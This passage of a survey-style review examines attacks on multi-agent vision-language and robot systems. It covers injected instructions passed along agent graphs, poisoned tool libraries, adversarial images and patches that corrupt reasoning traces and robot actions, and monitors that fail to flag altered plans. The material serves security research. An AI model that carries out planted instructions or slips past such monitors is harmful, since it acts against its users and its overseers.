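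In *Tipping the Dominos*, Liang, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested all five shapes with three multi-agent frameworks and three language models. The attacker places an instruction in a web page or file that an exposed agent will read. The attack succeeds if another agent, which may have no contact with the outside world, carries out the instruction. The attacker knows the graph but can't read the agents' messages or change them directly. The instruction contains a separate part for each agent along a planned route, so that each one passes on the rest.

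The attack succeeded in 40% to 78% of trials, depending on the system. The table gives the average of the published results for each shape. It also shows how much of its original meaning the instruction kept when the researchers let it spread without a planned route. They measured this by cosine similarity between embeddings of the original instruction and each agent's output.

| Shape | Average attack success | Similarity at the last agent |
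|---|---|---|
| Star | 64% | 0.00 |
| Tree | 61% | 0.00 |
| Ring | 57% | 0.90 |
| Chain | 54% | 0.90 |
| Mesh | 51% | 0.57 |

Liang and colleagues conclude that centralised systems are more vulnerable because a central agent can pass an instruction to many others. But the instruction survived best in chains and rings, where the attack succeeded less often. In stars and trees, it was lost before it reached the outermost agents. A message can therefore survive intact without making the target act on it, and an attacker who has planned a route doesn't need to reach every agent. The choice of model affected the success rate slightly more than the arrangement of agents did. The attack succeeded on average 66% of the time with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 50% with GPT-4o, both now old models.

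The attacks depended on planning. When the researchers chose routes at random, harmful instructions succeeded in no more than 10% of trials. The study is therefore weak evidence about false captions, because the attackers wrote their instruction to survive every step, whereas a caption such as "a motorcycle leans against a wall" contains no instruction about what to pass on. Some attacks entered through visible elements on a web page, but they travelled between agents as text.

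The researchers also tried two existing attacks that had succeeded 37% to 77% of the time on single agents. Neither succeeded on the multi-agent systems. An attack on a single agent counted as a success if the agent clicked a pop-up or gave a wrong output, while an attack on a multi-agent system had to make it do something more harmful, such as deleting a file, so the comparison doesn't show that the extra agents would have stopped a false answer.

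Older, text-only evidence, by contrast, seems to favour centralisation. In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) made one agent in each of six systems produce subtle errors. The systems wrote code, solved mathematics problems, translated sentences or judged text. Performance fell by 5.5% in hierarchical systems, where one agent stands above others that talk among themselves. It fell by 10.5% in flat systems, where all agents talk to each other, and by 23.7% in linear ones. Huang and colleagues attribute the smaller drop in hierarchical systems to the top agent, which can compare several answers to the same problem.

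Part of this difference may come from which agent the researchers made faulty. In both linear systems, the faulty agent wrote the code, and later agents mainly tested it. In one of the hierarchical systems, the faulty agent was one of two debaters, so the judge still heard from one that worked properly. The researchers tested only two systems of each type, and one of the linear systems handled only programming, the task that errors harmed most. Deliberate errors improved results in some systems, by up to 12.1% in one debate system that judged text.

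The two studies are compatible if the outcome depends on what information the central agent has. A central agent can reject a bad answer when it also receives competing ones, but if it receives a single false report and distributes it, the error spreads. In the car park, the root agent can compare the captioner's "motorcycle" with the detector's "bicycle". Removing the detector would hardly change the system's structure, but the root agent would lose its best chance of noticing the mistake.

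Both studies also used one model for all the agents in each system, as Yu and colleagues did. Their results therefore reflect any blind spots the agents share and can't show how much a mixture of models would help.

### When the tools themselves are false

A communication graph usually leaves out the tools that agents share. *FuncPoison* (2025) attacks these tools in two multi-agent driving systems based on language models. The agents in such systems share a library of functions to process sensor data and plan a route. An attacker who can alter the library can influence agents without changing a camera image or intercepting a message.

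The attack works because agents choose tools from the library by reading text instructions and activate them with a standard command format that an attacker can imitate. According to *FuncPoison*, the attack made the planned paths significantly less accurate, could target particular agents to produce coordinated errors, and evaded several kinds of defence.

This attacker needs access to the library, which someone submitting an image would not normally have. But a corrupted tool can produce a false report from an unaltered photograph. If the captioner and the detector in the car park both used a corrupted function to prepare the image, they might agree on "motorcycle", and the planner would receive no conflicting reports. Sending the original photograph through the same function again would not help.

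## Does step-by-step reasoning correct a false perception or build on it?

Step-by-step reasoning can correct a false perception or build on it. An agent that reasons in steps writes down more claims, so it has more chances to notice that two of them conflict. But it also has more chances to infer further claims from a false one, and these can seem to confirm it.

### How reasoning corrects or compounds an error

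Suppose the planner in the car park reads the false caption and gives a motorcycle a 70% chance and a bicycle 30%, or odds of 7 to 3. It then considers the detector's label, "bicycle", as a separate step. If the detector is five times as likely to return that label for a bicycle as for a motorcycle, the odds become 7 to 15, and the chance of a motorcycle falls to 32%. A planner that answered straight away might not have compared the two reports.

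Now suppose the planner reasons from the caption alone and concludes that the vehicle has an engine, that the space is for motor vehicles and that the owner rode there. These conclusions add no evidence, because they all come from the caption. But if the planner treats each one as a new observation that favours a motorcycle by three to one, the odds of a motorcycle rise to 63 to 1. The detector's label would then reduce them only to 63 to 5, a probability of 93%, and the planner might dismiss the label as a mistake.

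These numbers are invented, and language models don't calculate odds this way. But the example shows why reasoning needs information that doesn't depend on the false perception.

VLMs also build on their own mistakes when there is no attacker. According to *HopChain* (2026), perception errors were the most common type of failure in a large Qwen model's long reasoning traces, and later steps could look coherent while relying on flawed evidence. *Seeing Is Believing?* (2026), which tests models on visual illusions, attributes most errors to an initial misperception. Some traces in that study contradicted themselves repeatedly without settling the question, so exposing a conflict does not guarantee that the model will resolve it.

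### Where the attacker intervenes

Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *TRAP: Hijacking VLA CoT-Reasoning via Adversarial Patches*, describe a robot model that reasons before it acts. Their attack has nothing to do with Kang and colleagues' *TRAP*, which makes agents prefer one image over others. The robot model works in two stages:

*r*ₜ ~ *P*(*r*ₜ | *r*₁, …, *r*ₜ₋₁, *O*, *I*), then *a* ~ *P*(*a* | *R*, *O*, *I*),

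where *O* is the image, *I* the instruction, *R* the whole reasoning trace, *r*ₜ one piece of it and *a* the action. The image therefore affects the action both directly and through the trace.

An attacker who alters the image can corrupt both the model's perception of it and the reasoning trace. If the attacker instead writes into the trace, the image stays intact and the model could still check the trace against it. When another agent reads the trace, the altered text becomes part of its input, and that agent may have no image to check it against.

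### When an altered image changes the trace

Wang, Han and colleagues (2024) ran an early test in *Stop Reasoning! When Multimodal LLM with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Meets Adversarial Image*. They attacked small VLMs using bounded perturbations and white-box access. Their "answer attack" makes the model less likely to choose the correct answer to a multiple-choice question. Their "stop-reasoning attack" also pushes the model's first words towards a fixed answer format, so that it skips the reasoning. The table shows accuracy on questions about everyday photographs.

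| Model | No reasoning, no attack | No reasoning, answer attack | Reasoning, answer attack | Reasoning, stop-reasoning attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT4-7B | 61.4% | 0.8% | 16.1% | 2.9% |
| OpenFlamingo | 34.8% | 3.5% | 11.1% | 5.0% |
| LLaVA | 92.2% | 0.7% | 36.2% | 12.0% |

Reasoning seems to help, but the comparison is biased in its favour because the researchers used only questions that each model answered correctly when it reasoned, so accuracy with reasoning started at 100%. The difference reasoning made for LLaVA is too large for this bias to explain. OpenFlamingo fell to about a tenth of its starting accuracy with or without reasoning.

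Even LLaVA may not have corrected its false perceptions. The researchers examined 100 traces from each model and found that attacks usually succeeded when they changed a word crucial to the answer and usually failed when they changed only incidental details. They attribute the extra robustness to the difficulty of changing the right words, which doesn't require the model to notice a contradiction and resolve it.

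Results on newer reasoning models are mixed. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, found that more reasoning usually made attacks on OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini less successful, with important exceptions. Images may be one exception, since *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that a version of o1 that accepts images was far less accurate on attacked images than on clean ones.

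*Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword* (Trinh, Akhtar and Azam, 2026) compares reasoning designs more directly, in robotics. It tests three vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction into a robot's movements, on simulated tabletop tasks. OpenVLA-OFT acts without a reasoning step, DeepThinkVLA first writes a plan in text, and RD-VLA runs its internal features through the same computation 12 times without writing anything.

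The researchers altered the camera images, the written plan or the movements, one at a time, and ran 600 trials per model in each condition. The table shows the share of tasks completed when they altered the images. Both attacks had a bound of 8/255 and white-box access, except that the one-step attack on RD-VLA used images built to mislead DeepThinkVLA. This probably makes RD-VLA look more robust than it is.

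| Model | Reasoning | No attack | Random noise | One-step attack | Ten-step attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | None | 96.5% | 89.0% | 83.5% | 18.2% |
| DeepThinkVLA | Written | 93.0% | 92.7% | 55.8% | 49.8% |
| RD-VLA | Hidden loop | 89.2% | 14.8% | 65.2% | 0.0% |

The model with written reasoning did best against the ten-step attack but worst against the one-step attack. The model with the hidden loop did worst under random noise and the ten-step attack. The ten-step attack is the better guide to the worst case, but the models also differ in size, training and how they produce movements, so reasoning may not explain the gap. When Trinh and colleagues switched off DeepThinkVLA's written plan under random noise, the result differed by only 1.5 percentage points, which could easily be chance. That test doesn't show what the plan contributed under the ten-step attack.

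With noise added to the movements instead, all three models failed at about the same noise level. Each model succeeded at least 76% of the time with moderate noise and at most 9% of the time with heavy noise. This makes sense because the noise enters after any reasoning has finished.

The researchers also tested whether errors compound inside the hidden loop. They measured amplification as *ρ* = ‖Δ*a*‖/*ε*, the size of the change in the robot's movements divided by the bound on the pixel changes. If each pass multiplied the error by 1.19, 12 passes would amplify it about twice as much as 8, because 1.19⁴ ≈ 2. But *ρ* was 48.7 with 8 passes and 49.0 with 12. The loop made the robot fragile, but the extra passes didn't make the problem worse. This is weak evidence about written reasoning, because a loop may settle on an output and change little after that, while each new sentence in a trace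 can add another false claim.

Huang, Zhu and colleagues wanted the robot to take a specific wrong action. They place a printed pattern, such as a tablecloth, in front of the robot and leave the user's instruction unchanged. With white-box access, they choose the pattern to minimise

*L*(trace) + *λ*₁*L*(action) + *λ*₂*L*(content) + *λ*₃*L*(smoothness).

The first two terms measure how far the robot's trace and movements are from the ones the attacker wants, and the other two make the pattern look more natural. The weights *λ* set how much each term counts. In simulation, the researchers ignored appearance and measured how often the robot completed the attacker's task.

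| What the pattern targets | MolmoAct | InstructVLA | GraspVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random pattern) | 1.0% | 3.4% | 0.3% |
| Movements only | 9.7% | 6.8% | 0.0% |
| Trace only | 49.5% | 4.0% | 69.0% |
| Trace and movements | 48.1% | 33.7% | 75.8% |

MolmoAct's reasoning trace includes a path for the robot arm, and GraspVLA's includes a box around the object. For both models, attacking the trace worked much better than attacking the movements. The experiment doesn't show that a robot without reasoning would be safer, because every model in the comparison reasons.

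The attack also worked on a physical robot running GraspVLA, though less reliably. When asked to pick up a carrot, the robot turned towards a knife in at least one reasoning step in 13 of 15 trials, but it completed the attacker's task in only 5. In some of the other trials, it apparently recovered or at least failed to finish the attacker's task.

Both robot studies test single systems, so applying their results to multi-agent systems is an inference. InstructVLA most resembles a multi-agent system, because a VLM writes subtasks and a separate low-level controller moves the arm. When the attack targeted only the trace, the VLM wrote the attacker's subtask, but the arm often repeated the same movements. A false plan can therefore disrupt the component that receives it without controlling what that component does.

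Some models try to check an image by looking more closely at part of it, but this may not help if they look at the same altered pixels. *Visual CoT Makes VLMs Smarter but More Fragile* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested models that crop the relevant region before answering. Across ordinary image damage and white-box attacks, these models lost 26.3% of their accuracy on average, compared with 18.6% for models that answered directly. They were still more accurate in 79 of 96 comparisons. The attacks look weak, since three of the four raised one standard model's accuracy on bird photographs. *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) gives a single example in which zooming in and highlighting failed to recover the evidence from an altered image.

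### When someone writes into the trace

Experimenters can edit an agent's trace directly, which shows how much control the trace has over what follows.

Before testing their pattern, Huang, Zhu and colleagues gave robots the trace from one task and the instruction from another. GraspVLA completed the trace's task 94.2% of the time and never completed the instruction's task. In the other two models, the trace and the instruction had roughly equal influence. GraspVLA's trace contains the position for grasping the object, so it is already close to an action.

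DeepThinkVLA depended much less on its written plan. When Trinh and colleagues replaced the object named in the plan with a random one, success fell by only about 8 percentage points, so the robot must often have completed the original task with the wrong object in its plan. The researchers also tried the reverse in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026), corrupting the instruction and supplying a clean reasoning trace. They describe the clean trace as an effective way to correct the robot.

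Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, tested reasoning VLMs on unaltered images, adding either a false caption before the question or a false opening to the model's own reasoning. Each substantially reduced the accuracy of five open models. After a false opening, two of these models gave the correct answer almost no probability, but adding a few words of doubt restored much of the lost probability, so the models could evidently still use the image.

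Closed models, including o3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, resisted the false reasoning better than open models did. They often noticed the conflict but didn't always resolve it correctly. One model reinterpreted a cooler as a "bucket" to fit the false caption. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers could insert the false reasoning directly into the open models but could only ask the closed ones to start from it.

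Training on a mixture of true and false hints helped models ignore false captions more than it helped them ignore false openings to their own reasoning. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a caption constrains models less than reasoning they appear to have begun themselves. If so, false reasoning may do more harm to the agent that wrote it than to an agent that receives it as a message.

### Does the trace reflect how the model reached its answer?

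A reasoning trace helps a reviewer check an answer only if the two are connected. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, successful attacks that targeted only the answer also changed the written reasoning in 84% to 100% of cases. Trinh and colleagues found that larger changes in DeepThinkVLA's plan tended to accompany larger changes in its movements, with a correlation of 0.44. But the altered image could have caused both changes, so neither result shows that a model acted on what it wrote.

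Zhao and colleagues found more direct signs of a gap by checking whether the conclusion in a trace matched the answer that followed, which is easier to measure than whether the trace describes the model's internal computation. After a false opening, many correct answers followed traces that had reached a different conclusion. The models that resisted false openings best were also the most likely to give answers that didn't match their traces. Suppressing the written reasoning altogether changed accuracy by between −2.3 and +6.2 percentage points, depending on the model and questions.

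This limits what a reviewer can catch by reading traces. Trinh and colleagues tested a monitor that compares DeepThinkVLA's plan with the user's instruction. Its score is the probability that it rates an attacked case as more suspicious than a clean one, where 0.5 is chance. The monitor scored 0.996 when they only swapped the object in the plan, but 0.493 when they also put the correct object's name back in. On altered images, it scored between 0.46 and 0.69.

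They also combined this monitor with one that looks for unusual movements, but no combination led to more completed tasks than using no monitor. This was inevitable because the monitor could only stop the robot, and the researchers counted every stop as a failure. Stopping the robot would still be useful in some cases, such as when it is reaching for a knife.

Huang, Zhu and colleagues had more success with checks that compared the trace with the instruction. For two of the three models, the checks used a separate object detector. The checks rejected 87% to 93% of attacks and accepted 77% to 87% of normal cases, but the researchers don't report testing them against an attacker who knew about them. The checks also work only if the instruction names the object. The car park user asks what is next to the van, so a trace about a motorcycle doesn't contradict the question.

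### When another agent reads the trace

None of these experiments has a second agent read an attacked reasoning trace. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* comes closest, but its second model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, classified altered images from another model's descriptions rather than its reasoning traces. When an easily misled VLM wrote the descriptions, letting Claude think for up to 16,000 tokens did not improve robustness. The car park planner is in a similar position to Claude.

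An agent that can see an unaltered image has a better chance of correcting a false perception. *MM-Snowball* (2026) tested single models in conversations that already contained false statements, and concluded that these statements suppress visual evidence but don't erase it. A reviewing agent with an unaltered image might therefore recover if directed back to it.

Sharing a trace could help or hinder the reviewer. If the planner sends its reasoning about the engine, the parking space and the owner, the reviewer receives four claims that support a motorcycle and one detector label that supports a bicycle. The reviewer may count the four claims as separate evidence. If the trace shows that they all came from the caption, the reviewer has a reason to give them no more weight than the caption.

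## How are threats divided into perception, communication and reasoning?

An attacker can alter what an agent perceives, what it receives from other agents, or how it reasons. Zhou and colleagues use these three possibilities as the layers of HAM³ (Hierarchical Attack Model for Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Systems), their model of attacks on multi-agent vision-language systems. They sort ten attacks into the three layers and report that attacks on reasoning worked best. The meaning of that result depends on what each layer contains, and some of the boundaries between layers are hard to justify.

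### The equations

Zhou and colleagues describe a system as a set of agents {*A*₁, …, *A*ₙ}. Each agent has tools, a memory, a way to communicate and a system prompt, which contains the standing instructions from its developer. The input *x* consists of an image and a text, and the system produces the answer

*y* = *F*(*x*; Θ),

where Θ stands for the models' parameters and the rules that coordinate the agents. This answer is simply the root agent's output, so the model needs to specify how each agent computes its output *o*.

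A leaf agent, which works directly on the input, computes

*o*ₐ = *f*³(*f*²(*f*¹(*x*ₐ))).

Here *x*ₐ is the input that agent *A* receives. The raised numbers are labels, not powers: *f*¹ is perception, *f*² is communication and *f*³ is reasoning. Each agent has its own version of these steps. An internal agent, which works on other agents' reports, computes

*o*ₐ = *f*³(*f*²(Φₐ(*o*₁, …, *o*ₖ))),

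where *o*₁ to *o*ₖ are the outputs of the *k* agents that report to it (its "children") and Φₐ combines them. An attacker may introduce a perturbation *δ*ₐˡ into any agent *A* at any layer *l*.

These equations leave out several things that matter in practice. An internal agent has no *f*¹, so an attacker can't perturb perception there, despite the rule that a perturbation may enter at any layer. An agent that reads both the image and other agents' reports, like those in Yu and colleagues' experiments on hallucination snowballing, fits neither equation. The internal agent also doesn't receive the user's question, which a planner needs. Memory and system prompts appear in neither equation, although three of the ten attacks change them directly. They may be implicit in the three steps, but the notation can't mark them as targets.

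### A false caption in the equations

In the car park, the captioner and the detector are leaf agents, and the planner, reviewer and root agent are internal. The altered photograph perturbs only the captioner's perception layer. The captioner's *f*¹ turns the photograph into features that resemble a motorcycle's. Its *f*² adds little, because no other agent has sent the captioner a message, and its *f*³ writes "a motorcycle leans against a wall beside a white van". The detector still returns boxes labelled "van" and "bicycle".

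The planner's Φ brings the caption and the boxes together. Its *f*² handles them as messages from two agents, and its *f*³ either notices the conflict or writes a plan that relies on the caption. The reviewer does the same with three inputs, and the root agent with four:

*o*(root) = *f*³(*f*²(Φ(caption, boxes, plan, review))).

The caption can reach the root agent by four routes: directly, through the plan, through the review, and through the plan and then the review. The root agent may therefore receive a caption, a plan and a review that all indicate a motorcycle, even though they all rely on one misread photograph. The detector's label can take the same four routes, but only if the planner and the reviewer pass it on.

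Under HAM³, an attack with its perturbation in the captioner's *f*¹ is a perception attack, even though the wrong final answer comes from the root agent's *f*³. Every agent after the captioner may be working as its developer intended. The equations are most useful for distinguishing where the perturbation is from where the wrong answer is produced.

The equations are less useful when one change affects several agents. If the photograph also fools the detector, the notation requires a second perturbation and doesn't show that both came from the same file. The equations also describe only a single pass through the system, so they can't represent a false caption that stays in shared memory and misleads the planner later, when the user asks about fuel.

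### The ten attacks

Zhou and colleagues propose six of the attacks themselves and take the other four from earlier work as baselines.

Two of the three perception attacks are baselines. Visual injection places instructions in the image, for instance as overlaid text, so that the agent treats them as legitimate. Textual injection places them in the text input. The new attack, joint injection, changes both:

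*x*′ = (*G*₁(image), *G*₂(text)),

where *G*₁ edits the image and *G*₂ writes misleading text. In one example from Zhou and colleagues, a woman is riding an elephant and the user asks what animal it is. The attacker alters the image and replaces the question with one about the colour of the horse she is riding. The system answers that the horse is brown. If the altered image does show a brown horse, the system has correctly answered the question it received. The abstract also mentions attacks on "fused" visual and textual representations, but this equation changes only the image and the text, before any model has combined them.

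All four communication attacks are new:

- Agent spoofing adds a fake agent or replaces a real one. A fake captioner in the car park could report a motorcycle whatever the photograph showed.
- Structural blocking makes agents wait for each other in a loop. The planner might wait for the reviewer's approval while the reviewer waits for a finished plan, so the user never gets an answer.
- Shared-memory pollution puts false records of earlier events into the short-term memory of several agents.
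- Shared-context injection puts the same misleading instruction into several agents' system prompts, so that their errors agree.

The blocking attack disrupts the system and also makes its equations impossible to evaluate. Each agent's output depends on its children's outputs, so the calculation has to start with agents that don't need reports from others. In a loop, every output depends on another that doesn't exist yet, so the calculation can't start.

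Zhou and colleagues list message tampering among the threats at this layer, but none of their four attacks simply changes a report in transit between agents. Such an attack would be the most direct way to test the effect of a false caption sent as a message. Spoofing the captioner is a similar test, but other odd behavior may give the spoofed agent away.

The reasoning layer has two baseline attacks, tool spoofing and role manipulation, and one new attack, trace injection. Tool spoofing adds fake tools alongside the genuine ones or replaces some genuine tools with fake ones. Role manipulation rewrites an agent's system prompt to change its identity, its authority or the limits on its behaviour. In trace injection, which Zhou and colleagues call "chain-of-thought injection", the attacker inserts a false step *r*\* at chosen positions in a trace [*r*₁, …, *r*ₜ] or replaces existing steps with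 it. For example, the planner's trace might gain a step stating that the vehicle is a motorcycle, even though both perception agents had reported a bicycle.

### What the attacker must control

The ten attacks require very different kinds of access. The last column of the table is a judgement about ordinary deployments, since HAM³ doesn't specify who the attacker is.

| Attack | Layer | Status | What the attacker must control | Who normally controls it |
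|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual injection | Perception | Baseline | An uploaded image | Whoever supplies the image |
| Textual injection | Perception | Baseline | The user's query or other input text | The user, or whoever supplies the text |
| Joint injection | Perception | New | The image and the user's query | The user, if they also supply the image |
| Agent spoofing | Communication | New | The list of agents and their links | The developer or operator |
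| Structural blocking | Communication | New | Agents' prompts, messages or routing | The developer or operator |
| Shared-memory pollution | Communication | New | Several agents' short-term memory | The system itself |
| Shared-context injection | Communication | New | Several agents' system prompts | The developer |
| Tool spoofing | Reasoning | Baseline | The set of available tools | The developer or a tool supplier |
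| Role manipulation | Reasoning | Baseline | One agent's system prompt | The developer |
| Trace injection | Reasoning | New | An agent's context, including its trace | The system itself |

Visual injection is the only one of the ten threats that an attacker can carry out just by supplying a photograph. Joint injection also requires control of the question. The user is usually the person a false answer would harm, so they have no reason to sabotage their own question, and a third party would have to rewrite it after the user typed it. A malicious user could supply both the image and the question, but then the likely victim is the company running the system or someone else who relies on its output.

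The other seven attacks require the attacker to change something inside the system. An attacker who can do that may not need a sophisticated method. For example, someone who can edit the root agent's system prompt could just tell it to answer "a motorcycle". The experiments insert these changes directly, so they show what happens once an attacker has access, but not how hard that access is to get.

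An attacker who cannot write to shared memory can sometimes corrupt it indirectly, if the altered photograph produces a false caption and the system stores it. But this attacker is limited to what the captioner can be made to write, whereas the memory attack in HAM³ lets the attacker choose the false record.

### When two layers involve the same edit

Shared-context injection changes the system prompt *p*ᵢ of every agent *i* in a chosen group Ω:

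*p*ᵢ′ = *G*(*p*ᵢ, *p*\*),

where *p*\* is the attacker's addition. If Ω contains only one agent, the attacker is adding text to a single system prompt, which is also how role manipulation works. Yet HAM³ puts shared-context injection in the communication layer and role manipulation in the reasoning layer.

Communication and reasoning attacks also overlap in how they work. According to Zhou and colleagues, an attacker can implement structural blocking by putting instructions into prompts. They implement trace injection by putting misleading instructions into the trace. Memory pollution adds false records that the agents later read. A language model receives its system prompt, memory, messages and trace as one long context, so at least five of the seven attacks on the inside of the system, three on communication and two on reasoning, work by inserting text into that context.

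Where the text appears can still matter. Zhao and colleagues found that training helped models ignore false captions more than it helped them ignore false openings to their own reasoning, which suggests that models treat the two differently. A clean test of the layers would insert the same false claim as a message, a memory and a reasoning step, and compare the results. The HAM³ attacks change the wording, the position and the number of affected agents together, so a difference between layers might come from any of the three.

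Tool spoofing is also hard to classify. Many of the tools in Zhou and colleagues' system are perception tools, such as object detectors. If a fake detector reports a motorcycle, the planner receives the same message as it would from a real detector that had misread the photograph, but HAM³ classifies the fake as a reasoning attack and the misreading as a perception attack. This distinction has some justification when the fake tool sits alongside the real one, because the attacker has to persuade the agent to choose the fake. That reason doesn't apply when the attacker replaces the real tool, because the agent no longer chooses between them.

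### A survey with seven layers

Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, draws on 116 papers to divide threats more finely, into seven layers: the foundation model, reasoning (which Chu calls "cognitive"), memory, tool execution, coordination between agents, the ecosystem (software and models from outside suppliers), and governance, which includes logs and accountability. Chu puts two vulnerable parts of a system in different layers if they rely on different assumptions about what to trust and need different defences.

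The argument for this approach is that it helps developers decide where to put a defence, which a label for the type of attack does not. A perturbed image and a poisoned document in an agent's memory are both "adversarial inputs", but a developer would defend against the image at the model and the document in the memory system.

Chu describes the attacker separately from the layer, along four dimensions:

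- Position: an outsider, a user with limited legitimate access, or someone who can tamper with a supplier's model or software.
- Knowledge: black-box, white-box, or "gray-box", which means knowing a model's design but not its parameters.
- Goal: stealing information, changing the system's behaviour, or stopping it from working.
- Persistence: a single interaction or a sustained campaign.

This captures differences that HAM³ misses. Agent spoofing and structural blocking are both communication attacks, but a spoofed captioner changes the system's answer, while a waiting loop keeps the system from answering. An outsider can carry out visual injection, whereas editing a system prompt usually takes an insider or a compromised supplier.

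The survey also classifies attacks by how long they take to cause harm. An instantaneous attack causes harm within one call to a model, while others take effect later in the session, in a future session, or at no fixed time. Under a strict reading, a false caption that misleads a planner is never instantaneous, because the captioner and the planner run in separate calls. But Chu classifies an attack that spreads between agents as both instantaneous and same-session, so the rule is looser in practice.

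The layers are also less distinct than the definition implies, because the tests for assigning attacks to them use different criteria. The memory layer's test is whether the attack writes something that takes effect when an agent reads it later. The tool layer's test includes whether the attack arrives in a tool's output, and the coordination layer's is whether the attack needs at least two agents. The car park attack could pass all three, since the planner might call the captioner as a tool, and the false caption misleads a second agent and stays in memory until the question about fuel. The perturbation itself would still belong in the foundation layer.

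Chu allows a paper to appear in several categories and, in doubtful cases, chooses the lower layer. A paper on an altered image that misleads a web agent goes in the foundation layer, while a paper on one that spreads among agents goes in the coordination layer. Chu classifies each paper by what it mainly studied, which is reasonable for mapping the literature but less helpful for tracing an attack. One person did all the coding, and Chu didn't measure whether a second person would agree.

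Chu also offers a theorem to show that defences don't carry over between layers. Suppose a detector reads data only from layer *i*, and an attack changes data only in a different layer *j*. Then

Pr(alert | attack) = Pr(alert | no attack).

The proof is that the detector's input is the same in both cases, so the attack can't affect whether the detector raises an alert. This is correct but has little relevance to attacks that spread. An altered photograph can't change the root agent's answer unless it first changes the caption or some other message, and a reviewer reading those messages then has different input. The reviewer may still miss the error because "motorcycle" is plausible, but the theorem doesn't explain that failure.

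### Entry, harm and access

Much of the confusion comes from using one label for three facts about an attack. The point of entry is the first thing the attacker changes. The point of harm is the output or action that contains a consequential error. Access is what the attacker must know or control to make the change.

| Example | Point of entry | Point of harm | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered car park photograph | The image file | The root agent's answer | Supplying the image and, for the best-tested attacks, knowing the encoder's parameters |
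| Misleading sign | The physical scene | The agent's plan or action | Being able to place the sign |
| Poisoned vision model | The model's training data | Any agent that relies on the model's output | Influence over the training data |
| False step in the planner's trace | The planner's context | The plan, and any answer based on it | Writing to the planner's context |

A threat from a sign can enter and cause harm far from the system's internal messages. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) describes how words or symbols in a scene can alter both what an agent perceives and how it reasons, with examples from autonomous driving. Whoever put up the sign may not have intended any harm. The agent can't ignore all signs, because it needs some of them to act safely.

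An attack with a single point of entry can also harm many agents. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) considers a vision model that an attacker has corrupted through its training data. In a system with one agent, the damage stays with that agent. If the model's image embeddings go into a shared index, every agent that searches the index may get bad results. The label "perception" is accurate in both cases but doesn't reflect the difference in scale.

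Attacks at the same layer can also require different levels of access to the model. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) classifies attacks by the layer where they originate, and describes perception attacks as typically black-box, needing only the ability to send requests to a model. But the encoder attacks of Zini and colleagues and of Zhang and colleagues, which also target perception, require white-box access. Attackers with the same knowledge at the same layer may also control different amounts of the input. On a web page, for example, a seller might control one product picture while the site's owner controls everything around it.

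A threat model can also classify attackers by their access to the model instead of by layer. *When Alignment Fails* (2025), which studies robot models that turn images and instructions into movements, separates white-box attackers from black-box ones and treats black-box attacks as the most realistic for deployed systems. This distinction helps in judging whether an attack is feasible, but it doesn't explain how an altered image leads to the wrong movement.

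Dividing threats into layers helps describe how an error reached the final answer. Suppose two systems both answer "a motorcycle", one because the captioner misread the photograph and the other because someone altered the planner's trace. Checking the original photograph with a different model might correct the first system, but it would not help the second if the planner kept using its altered trace. To tell the two cases apart, an investigator needs a record of what each agent received and wrote, as well as the final answer.

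## How can the passage of an attack through a system be measured?

A final attack success rate doesn't show where an attack gained or lost strength. Suppose an altered photograph makes the car park system answer "a motorcycle" in 30% of runs. The captioner may misread the photograph in 90% of runs, with the planner accepting a third of the false captions. Or the captioner may misread it in only 30% of runs, with the planner accepting every false caption. In the first case, the developer should replace the captioner, while in the second, a crude check on the captions might help more.

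Measuring an attack at several stages can tell such systems apart. *AgentHijack* (Liu, Sun et al., 2026) placed an altered image on web pages visited by computer-operating agents and scored 600 cases at three stages. The model wrote the attacker's command in 84.5% of cases, the agent's software recognised the command as an action in 47.0%, and the command had its intended effect, such as deleting a folder, in 20.3%. The researchers measured the first figure outside the running agent, so the drop to 47.0% may partly reflect the change of setting. The other two figures come from running agents, where more than half of the recognised commands did not have their intended effect.

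Studies also differ in which stage they count as success. According to *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), some count a click on the attacker's content, while others require the agent to achieve the attacker's objective. Other measures include the infection ratio, which is the share of a population of agents that an attack has reached, and the four metrics that Zhou and colleagues use for HAM³.

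### Agent Robustness Evaluation

*Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents* (Wu, Shah and colleagues, 2024) introduces Agent Robustness Evaluation (ARE), a method for following an attack from one component to the next. ARE represents an agent as a graph. Each node is a component, such as a captioner or the policy model, which chooses the agent's actions. Each edge carries one component's output to another. Two further nodes represent the environment the agent observes and the end of the task.

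Every edge *e* has a weight *λ*(*e*), which measures how much of the attack crosses it. The calculation starts with a single output *c*, such as one caption. Its adversarial influence, AdvIn(*c*), is the tightest upper bound on the expected attack success rate if the edge carries *c* and the attacker interferes with nothing further along. The weight is the average over all the outputs that cross the edge:

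*λ*(*e*) = E[AdvIn(*c*)], with *c* drawn from *p*ₑ,

where *p*ₑ is the distribution of outputs on the edge after the attack has affected the earlier components.

In the experiments, AdvIn is always 0 or 1. A caption scores 1 if a policy model that followed it perfectly would achieve the attacker's goal, and an action scores 1 if it leads to that goal. *λ* is then the share of outputs that score 1.

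Wu and colleagues give an example in which 80% of captions carry the attacker's goal and the policy model follows them half the time. In the car park, 80 of 100 captions would describe a motorcycle, and the planner would write 40 plans for a motorcycle. The edge from the captioner to the planner has *λ* = 0.8, because a different planner could have followed all 80 captions. The edge leaving the planner has *λ* = 0.4, because a later component that only follows the plans can produce the attacker's answer at most 40 times. The planner therefore halves *λ*. The 0.8 would still hold if the developer replaced the planner, because it depends only on the components before the planner.

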